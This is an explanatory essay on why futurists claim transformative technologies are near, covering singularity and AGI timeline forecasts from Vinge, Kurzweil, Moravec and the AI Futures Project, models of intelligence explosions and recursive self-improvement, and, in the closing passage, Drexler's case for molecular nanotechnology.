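# The imminence claim in futurist predictions: why transformative technologies are said to be near, and how that belief lasts

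## What an imminence claim says

Since the invention of the computer in the 1940s, scientists, engineers and writers have predicted that one technology or another will soon transform human life, and many have named a year. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), expects a machine to converse in text indistinguishably from a person by 2029, and people to merge with their machines around 2045. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put "powerful AI" perhaps one or two years away and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable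 than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

All three men predict a change in human life as a whole, and say it will or may come within the expected lifetime of most of their audience. They argue from something they can already observe, such as a trend in computer hardware or in the tasks that machines can do. Each is making an imminence claim, the claim that a transformative technology will arrive soon, usually within the audience's lifetime.

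### Four technologies

Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the conversational test to which Kurzweil's 2029 date refers. In 1956 ten scientists met for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which many people regard as the start of AI as a field. In their funding proposal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014), they conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and they hoped for a significant advance from one summer's work. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, but futurists adopted it without the claim about minds.

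Molecular nanotechnology is the American engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines called assemblers. Drexler published a technical argument for it in 1981 and a popular book, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986. His proposal is far more ambitious than most of what laboratories now call nanotechnology, which can be almost any work with very small structures.

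Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing until people live well beyond the longest lives on record. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey has been its best-known advocate since the early 2000s. He popularised the idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Kurzweil has put a date on this technology too. According to the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service, one of the key ideas of his 2024 book is that AI applied to medicine will solve ageing within five to ten years.

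The singularity is a predicted period in which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change in ways no one can predict. Vinge traces the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in history. Vinge takes the mechanism from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

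These predictions depend on one another. Kurzweil expects AI to defeat ageing and nanotechnology to connect brains to computers, so a delay in one technology would push back his dates for the others. Vinge's prediction depended less on any single technology. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI programs, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain), so the failure of AI alone would not have refuted him.

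### Event, date and reason

An imminence claim has three parts: an event, a date and a reason for the date.

The event is whatever would have to happen for the claim to come true. Defining it loosely can hide a real disagreement between two predictors or suggest one that doesn't exist. Vinge's singularity begins when somebody creates intelligence greater than human. Kurzweil's is the later merger with machines, which he expects to multiply human intelligence millions of times. According to a summary of his 2005 reasoning by the research group AI Impacts, he declined to call the early 2030s a singularity because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. So the fifteen-year gap between Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 comes mostly from their different definitions. Kurzweil expects AI to pass the human level by 2029, which is inside Vinge's window.

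Even a named test may need more detailed rules. Turing did not specify how to run his, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote their own rules for a bet on it. Kurzweil describes their version as much harder to pass than other interpretations, so a program could pass another version of the Turing test years before it settled the bet.

The date may be a calendar year, a range of years or a number of years from the present. Someone who reads "within thirty years" long after publication can restart the count without noticing. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year claims for thirty years, and Vinge gave calendar years to prevent this misreading. His two versions do not quite agree, because thirty years from 1993 ended in 2023, while his range of calendar years runs to the end of 2030.

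Predictors also commit themselves to different degrees. Vinge's "surprised" has no number attached. Amodei committed himself to even less, because he added that powerful AI could also be considerably further out, so arrival in 2027 or 2050 would fit his sentence equally well. The news outlet Semafor kept the two years in its summary but left out the longer possibility, and an omission like that easily turns a "could" into a forecast.

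The reason connects the date to evidence. Kurzweil's reason is that information technology gets exponentially cheaper. Amodei pointed to AI systems that had become able to do tasks that take people several hours. The evaluation group METR had recently estimated that one of Anthropic's models could complete tasks that take people about four hours, with 50 per cent reliability.

Vinge based his prediction on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. That would be between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. Some participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, in which case the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude (ten billion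 times) too weak. Vinge accepted that if they were right, the singularity might never come, and hardware performance would instead begin to level off in the early 2000s.

Readers can test a bare date only by waiting for it, but they can check a stated reason earlier. In 2005, for example, a reader could compare Vinge's account with the hardware of the time, twenty-five years before the window closed.

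### Possible, inevitable, urgent

People who claim that a technology is imminent often also claim that it is possible, that it is inevitable, and that we should prepare for it now. A technology that is going to arrive, soon or eventually, must be possible, but a possible technology may never arrive.

Believing that a technology is near is different from believing that it is possible, inevitable or urgent. A researcher may think human-level AI is possible, because the brain is a physical system and engineers can in principle reproduce what it does, yet expect the work to be so expensive that nobody finishes it. She may think competition makes human-level AI inevitable, but only after three centuries. Or she may think present methods will probably succeed by 2035, but that if they fail, investors will abandon the project for good. Even if she gives human-level AI only a one in twenty chance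 this century, she can still want safety research to start today if she thinks the harm could be very great and the research slow.

Real authors combine the claims in similar ways. Vinge held that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage that somebody will want. Yet he took seriously the arguments that it cannot happen. Bostrom thinks an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if we knew its probability was moderately small. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that somebody will eventually build AGI and might do so soon, that the world should therefore be ready, and that the group cannot confidently predict a year.

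The distinction matters because people easily confuse evidence for one claim with evidence for another. An advocate who shows that physics permits assemblers has not given a reason to expect them by any particular year. Failed dates for AI likewise do not show that AI is impossible, as Bostrom points out about the early predictions.

### Points, windows, medians and modes

A point date is a single year, such as Kurzweil's 2029. A window is a range, such as Vinge's 2005 to 2030. Forecasters who think in probabilities spread their belief over many years, and then have to choose which feature of the spread to report. The median date is the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The modal date is the single most likely year. Invented numbers show how far apart the two can be:

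| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 13% | 39% |
| 2030 | 10% | 49% |
| 2031 | 8% | 57% |
| Later, or never | 43% | |

A forecaster whose modal date is 2028 and whose median is 2031 can truthfully tell one audience that the technology is most likely to arrive in 2028, and another that it will probably not arrive before 2031. The mode is often earlier than the median because the technology cannot arrive in the past but could arrive far in the future, which gives the distribution a long late tail.

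The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI agents that write software become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research itself, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. A footnote explains that the scenario depicts something like the authors' mode, the timing they consider most likely, and that their median is somewhat later. Many people nonetheless took the title for a point date.

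Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI employee, had a median of 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his modal date and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. Eli Lifland, a co-author, then had a median of 2031 for AGI. He said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that basically everyone on the team nonetheless saw the scenario's timing as among the most likely or close to it. *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author also worked on the project, suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

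When the group published new estimates some months later, several newspapers reported that it had delayed its prediction. The AI Futures Project objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old modal date with its new median. With the invented numbers above, that comparison would show a three-year delay even if the forecaster had not changed her mind. The group's medians had also moved later (they moved earlier again in 2026), so the newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later but wrong about how far. The group is partly at fault, since it admits that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

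Predicted dates can also be fixed or receding. A fixed date stays the same as time passes. Kurzweil first gave 2029 as the date for the Turing test in 1999, and he has kept it since. When an interviewer for the radio programme Science Friday asked whether the singularity might now come before 2045, he said he was sticking with his prediction. A receding date moves later as time passes, so the event stays about equally far away.

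It can be hard to tell whether a predicted date has been pushed back. In April 2024 the entrepreneur Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, some twenty months away. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, sixteen months away. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a persistent critic of such forecasts, says that Musk "quietly" pushed his prediction back from 2025 to 2027. That is a natural reading, but the two predictions describe different events, and superhuman skill at every digital task is arguably harder to achieve, so Musk may have moved the date, set a harder standard, or both.

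### Two decades as a convenient distance

Bostrom writes that in the 1940s predictors often placed human-level AI about twenty years ahead, and that the expected date has since moved back by one year per year. He calls two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change" because it is near enough to hold attention but far enough away to allow for a string of breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Shorter predictions are easier to check, since a technology that will have a big impact in five or ten years is usually in limited use already, and one that will reshape the world in under fifteen probably exists as a laboratory prototype. Bostrom adds that twenty years may be close to what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the damage a bold prediction can do to their reputation.

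In *How long before superintelligence?*, first published in the 1990s, Bostrom (2006) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

Bostrom's remark is about what suits predictors. Only a count of past predictions could settle whether the dates really cluster around twenty years ahead, regardless of when people make them. If they do, the cause might be ambition, hope, or the difficulty of seeing past the next few breakthroughs. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide to Bostrom's book, pairs the remark with a related suspicion, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that favourable predictions fall just within the predictor's own expected lifetime. Careers and lifetimes end at different times, so the two ideas imply different dates for a forecaster of thirty and a forecaster of seventy.

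A prediction can suit the person who makes it and still be right. The predictions of 2026 also do not fit the pattern that Bostrom described. Amodei and Musk said one or two years, which is short enough for the public to hold them to account while they are still running their companies. They may have better evidence than earlier predictors had, or very short dates may be convenient in other ways.

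## The argument from exponential trends

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 because computing keeps getting cheaper at an exponential rate. Moravec, the roboticist whose estimate Vinge reported, had been working out dates in a similar way since the 1970s. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some measure of computing, such as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, grows exponentially, which means that it doubles at regular intervals.
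2. The growth will continue.
3. Human ability corresponds to some level of that measure.
4. Machines that reach the level will have the ability, or will acquire it soon afterwards.

If all four are true, human-level AI should arrive about when the curve reaches the level. Advocates get from there to the singularity by adding I. J. Good's argument that intelligent machines would design better ones.

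### The brain in calculations per second

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A human retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

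The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec thought would match the human brain. But he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do the work of one person, so he asked when the same power would cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would match the brain before 2030. The date depends heavily on the growth rate used. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS to work with, so reaching 100 million would take between seventeen and eighteen doublings. That would happen in about 2016 if capacity doubled every year, or about 2033 if it doubled every two years.

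Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the human brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. By about 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion human brains.

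### Whether the growth continues

Kurzweil expects the growth to continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so better computers speed up the design of still better ones. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further. He regards this as a general property of both biological and technological evolution, but his best measurements are of computers. He plotted the speed that $1,000 bought for 49 famous calculating machines and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

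He also gave a small mathematical model. Let V be the power of computers per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially too, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The formula he prints for rising spending grows only as the exponential of t², but solving his equations gives a double exponential.) The model has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know.

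Critics reply that nothing grows exponentially forever. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until the food runs out, and their numbers follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Kurzweil uses the same example himself. He accepts that every particular way of building computers follows an S-curve, but says a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limits. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, tubes to transistors and transistors to integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

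Moravec supported his argument with a good example from chipmaking. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about three micrometres wide, experienced engineers published many articles on why progress would soon stop. They warned that chips would overheat, stray radiation would corrupt the memory, and the light used to etch the patterns was too coarse. Instead, progress sped up. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but the engineers perfecting existing processes had barely noticed them. When similar articles appeared in 1996, Moravec discounted them.

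Four changes of method are some evidence, but no guarantee, that there will be a fifth. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) repeats an old complaint that Kurzweil ignores the diversions and dead ends in the history of technology. A chart of famous machines does leave those out, which is probably part of why it looks so smooth. Still, for the argument to work, growth only has to last until computers reach the level of the brain, and an S-curve that flattens after that doesn't change the date. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 80 trillion calculations per second at standard precision. The units are only loosely comparable, but that is close to Moravec's figure for the brain and a few hundred times below Kurzweil's.

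### Why the singularity always looks near

On a chart with a linear scale, exponential growth looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, and the rise always appears at the right-hand edge, where the present is. Kevin Kelly's 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on his blog The Technium, explains why it is a mistake to conclude from this shape that something extraordinary is about to happen.

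Suppose a quantity doubles every two years. It grows 32-fold in ten years, so the last decade added about 97 per cent of today's level. This is true whatever year "today" is. A chart drawn in 1970 would show a steep rise just before 1970. On a chart drawn to scale in 2000, that rise looks flat, and the steep part comes just before 2000. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing such a graph in 1800 and finding that the singularity was imminent. The apparent bend depends on where the chart ends, so it can't be used to predict when something will happen.

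Kelly also attacked a chart of Kurzweil's that plots the major events of evolution and history, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its line to the present day, which seemed to show the singularity already happening. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called this extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and even then must check that some method is available to keep the growth going. He used the double-logarithmic chart only to show that the pace had quickened.

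But he conceded Kelly's main point, that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He replied that the level the curve has reached still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, a few thousand scientists took an interest. When the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the curve had the same shape, but the growth changed how ordinary people lived.

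This reply works, provided that the forecaster can name the level that matters. If the quantity now stands at P, doubles every T years and has to reach L, the wait is T × log₂(L/P) years. Kurzweil's formula puts the computing power that $1,000 bought in 2000 at about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second. Constant doubling times then give these dates:

| Level to reach (calculations per second) | Doublings from 2000 | Date if doubling takes one year | Date if it takes two years |
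|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec's brain) | 15 | 2015 | 2031 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil's brain) | 23 | 2023 | 2046 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ (a thousand times Kurzweil's) | 33 | 2033 | 2066 |

A thousandfold error in the level amounts to only ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This is why Kurzweil was relaxed about the uncertainty in his estimate of the brain's computing power. In his formula, where the doubling time keeps shrinking, a brain a thousand times more powerful than he estimated delays the date only from about 2023 to 2032. Even the ten orders of magnitude that worried some participants at Vinge's 1992 workshop amount to about 33 doublings.

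Critics can move the predicted date much further by disputing the growth rate than by disputing the estimate of the brain's computing power. If doubling takes two years instead of one, the wait doubles, and Kurzweil's 2023 becomes 2046 even if his estimate for the brain stays the same.

### Who pays for the computer

A predicted date also depends on how much someone will spend. To estimate when hardware would reach the human level, Grace (2015) listed four figures she would need: the current cost of computing, the rate at which it gets cheaper, the amount of computing that would match a brain, and the sum that somebody would probably spend on it.

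Moravec's changing dates show how much the last of these matters. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could link a million chips and reach that level in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a project, and he allowed twenty years for a supercomputer built with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to 10¹³ and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach it in 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 10¹⁴, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

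His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which is fewer than seven doublings. Over the same period, his assumed budget fell from billions of dollars to $1,000, which is more than twenty halvings. His predicted date moved by more than forty years mostly because he stopped believing that anyone would pay for a giant machine.

AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computing, so the assumption Moravec abandoned was closer to the truth. He partly foresaw the reason in 1998, when he wrote that large computers "at the factory" would do the learning and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. He didn't reconsider whether this made a very expensive learning machine worth building, though it clearly could, since the cost would be spread over all the copies.

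### From computing power to ability

The premise that machines with enough computing power will have human abilities has always been the most disputed of the four. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, rejected it. He thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If he was right, nobody could use trends in hardware prices to predict when AI would arrive.

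Moravec replied that early AI progressed slowly because researchers lacked computing power, which they had mistaken for a lack of ideas. Between 1960 and 1990 the price of computing fell enormously, but AI researchers used the savings to equip more research groups with cheaper machines, and a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. After that their computing power doubled yearly, and programs that could read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles soon followed. Good programs for reading printed letters appeared when workstations reached about 10 MIPS, and versions that learned new typefaces from examples appeared at about 100 MIPS.

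That explanation of three slow decades is fair, but it rests on tasks that machines could already do by 1998. Moravec's check on his estimate of the brain's computing power is weaker. The chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for a human. He took this as support because he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, and 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible.

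Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he preferred to get the software by copying it from the brain. He argued that scanners were also improving exponentially, and that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to map a living brain from inside its capillaries. In his reply to Kelly, he estimated that researchers would need about twenty years to work out how the brain's several hundred regions operate. He considered this manageable because the human genome, with its repetitions removed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. The genome's small size suggests that the brain's initial design is fairly compact, but it is weak evidence of how long people will need to understand the brain that develops from it.

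The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), thought this way of setting dates was mistaken. Researchers in his field can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody must answer first, and to hedge when asked how long the original problem will take. He pointed out that a field can make good progress without being on track to reach its final goal within our lifetimes. If forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away, with some chance of a surprise.

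In a comment on Aaronson's post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that Moore's law was useless for estimating when AI would arrive, because that depends on research breakthroughs, whose timing is very hard to predict. But he thought Aaronson had made the opposite mistake and treated not knowing how to build AI as knowing that it was far away. According to Yudkowsky, heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before it was achieved.

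Yudkowsky's point has held up well, and Aaronson's guess now looks much too long. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who notes that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers got there without a map of the brain, by training very large neural networks on text and on problems with checkable answers. Kurzweil had mentioned networks that learn from written documents as another route, but the outcome fits Moravec's account better, since he expected learning programs to improve as researchers got more computing power. Because researchers did not wait for a $1,000 machine, the outcome doesn't confirm either man's estimate of the brain's computing power.

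### Good's feedback argument

The discussion so far concerns machines that match people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once machines designed better machines. Six years later, in a passage that Vinge quotes, he strengthened "clearly" to "unquestionably".

Good's first step, from superhuman intelligence to superhuman design, is hard to fault. But an explosion also requires improvements to keep coming, and to come fast enough. Kelly asked whether people are clever enough to start the process. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant, yet no chimpanzee can build a mind cleverer than its own, and Kelly thought we simply assume that we can. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack the physical means to create technology, whereas people already look inside the brain and simulate parts of it.

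The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the conditions mathematically. Let A be the capability of AI. A common model of the feedback is

dA/dt = kAʳ

where r measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, and all the doublings, infinitely many of them, would be over within two years. If r is ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and there is no explosion, although AI is improving itself the whole time.

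The economics of research gives some idea of what determines r. Twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work. Economists represent this with an exponent λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly. If AI does the research, and A stands for how efficiently it uses a fixed stock of computers, then r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra research from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. We can't tell from Good's argument which is larger.

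Other assumptions give even slower growth. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describes a model in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which is barely faster than a straight line. According to the post, machine design may very plausibly resemble chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns, and this possibility is enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably".

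Ord adds a limit that most models leave out, the time each cycle of improvement takes. Each new system has to be trained before it can design its successor. If training always takes at least a month, capability can grow enormously but can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Advocates only need the model to fit for a while, since a great deal could happen in that time.

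### Extrapolating abilities instead of hardware

Most forecasters who use exponential trends today extend a trend in what AI systems can do, and no longer estimate the computing power of the brain.

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes skilled people, which it knows or estimates, and most of the tasks are in software. According to the essay *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, the time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and the most recent doubling took only four. As with hardware, the doublings can be projected forward. Going from a horizon of four hours to a working month of 160 hours would take a little over five doublings, or about three years at the slower pace and less than two at the faster one. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would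 take nine doublings, or about five years at the slower pace and three at the faster one.

The threshold is hard to choose because nobody knows what time horizon a system would need before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Some forecasters therefore extend a different trend, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Suppose AI makes the programmers at a leading company twice as fast. A speed-up of one means no help, so the forecaster subtracts one and assumes that the remainder doubles every, say, five months. If the company could do without its human programmers at a speed-up of about twenty, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

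Here the threshold is easier to define, but the present level is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their coding about fourfold on average. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Under the same assumptions as before, a starting speed-up of 4 puts the threshold 13 months away, and one of 1.1 puts it 38 months away. As with Kurzweil's brain estimate, a large error in the level moves the date less than one might expect, while the wait changes in proportion to any error in the doubling time.

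These methods address much of McCarthy's objection. If AI systems already do four-hour tasks, forecasters don't have to assume that the right software will be available once the hardware is ready, because the trend they are extending includes the software. They also don't need a theory of how neurons compute.

They still have to assume that the trend continues and that the tasks resemble real work. A test needs tasks with clear answers, and much of a programmer's or researcher's job has none. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Forecasters who rely on these trends may soon have to extend them from less reliable data.

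### Whether the loop is strong enough

Researchers can also use the new trends to look for Good's feedback directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, is the most direct public evidence so far. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The team tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

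Estimates of the acceleration vary widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the team includes models from other companies. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop.) He writes that a naive extrapolation suggests the full loop may be less than a year away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more careful, saying that a system able to design and develop its own successor without human help does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

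A doubled pace does not show that an explosion will follow. If r were ½ in Ord's equation, AI would still speed up research for a while compared with people working alone, but each doubling of capability would take longer than the last. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks we are in roughly that situation. He estimates from the best current data that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has.

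Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, summarizes its argument in three points. OpenAI's own data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. And Naam saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating. METR's finding, published less than six weeks later, is evidence against that last claim, at least for one company. Naam's point about costs has more support. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, much of the progress of recent years has depended on budgets growing at a rate that cannot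 continue. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Other critics look for bottlenecks in the research process. In a note of September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that handing tasks to AI is not the same as faster progress, let alone an explosion. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. He says they ship software moderately faster, but it's unclear how much users benefit, and the companies still need people. He expects the same in research, with people doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, predicts that extra AI agents will increasingly repeat each other's work, the same effect that economists represent with λ. Data may also run short, although optimists quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence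 race* expect AI to generate its own training material.

Patel disagrees with most of this. Smith quotes him as saying that AI research has checkable answers, as mathematics and competitive programming do, and that in every field where AI could practise thousands of times against such answers, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person, so research would speed up sharply once AI's work was as good. This is a serious argument, and it rests on experience that critics in Aaronson's day did not have. But finding out whether a new training method works at full scale requires a large and expensive experiment, while checking a proof does not. The more AI research depends on such experiments, the less the mathematical precedent applies, and the more Ord's limit on the time for each loop matters.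 In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also concedes to the sceptics that current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and that this holds back their productivity.

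## The argument from physical possibility: molecular nanotechnology

Kurzweil and Moravec took a trend and worked out when it would reach a certain level. Drexler's argument for molecular nanotechnology starts instead from chemistry and physics. It gives a reason to think that assemblers could exist but no estimate of when, so the claim that they are near needs separate support.

### Drexler's case

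Drexler pointed out in *Engines of Creation* that every living cell is full of molecular machines. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into a protein in the order it specifies. Bacteria swim with a rotary motor that can change speed and reverse. Biologists had taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty molecules and mixed these in a test tube, where they reassembled into working ribosomes. So programmable machines of this size can exist, even outside a living thing.

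Drexler then argued that engineers could do better than evolution. Cells make their machines mostly from proteins, which are soft and flexible. Engineers could use stiff materials such as diamond and design each part for its purpose without violating any law of nature.

Drexler also described a route to molecular nanotechnology. By 1986 genetic engineers could make bacteria produce proteins to order. He expected biochemists to design proteins that would serve as motors and bearings, and to build from them tiny robot arms that could handle single molecules. Those arms would help to build better machines. Nobody could yet predict how a long protein chain would fold, and some biochemists despaired of designing proteins soon. Drexler answered that designing a protein was easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because engineers could choose to design only proteins that fold predictably.

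*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, worked out the engineering. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid until they collide. In mechanosynthesis, Drexler's alternative, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot, so that the reaction happens there and nowhere else. Heat makes everything at this scale shake, so the machine has to be stiff. If k is the stiffness of the arm, T the absolute temperature and k_B Boltzmann's constant, the tip typically strays from its intended position by

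σ = √(k_B T / k)

At room temperature, thermal vibration displaces an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom.

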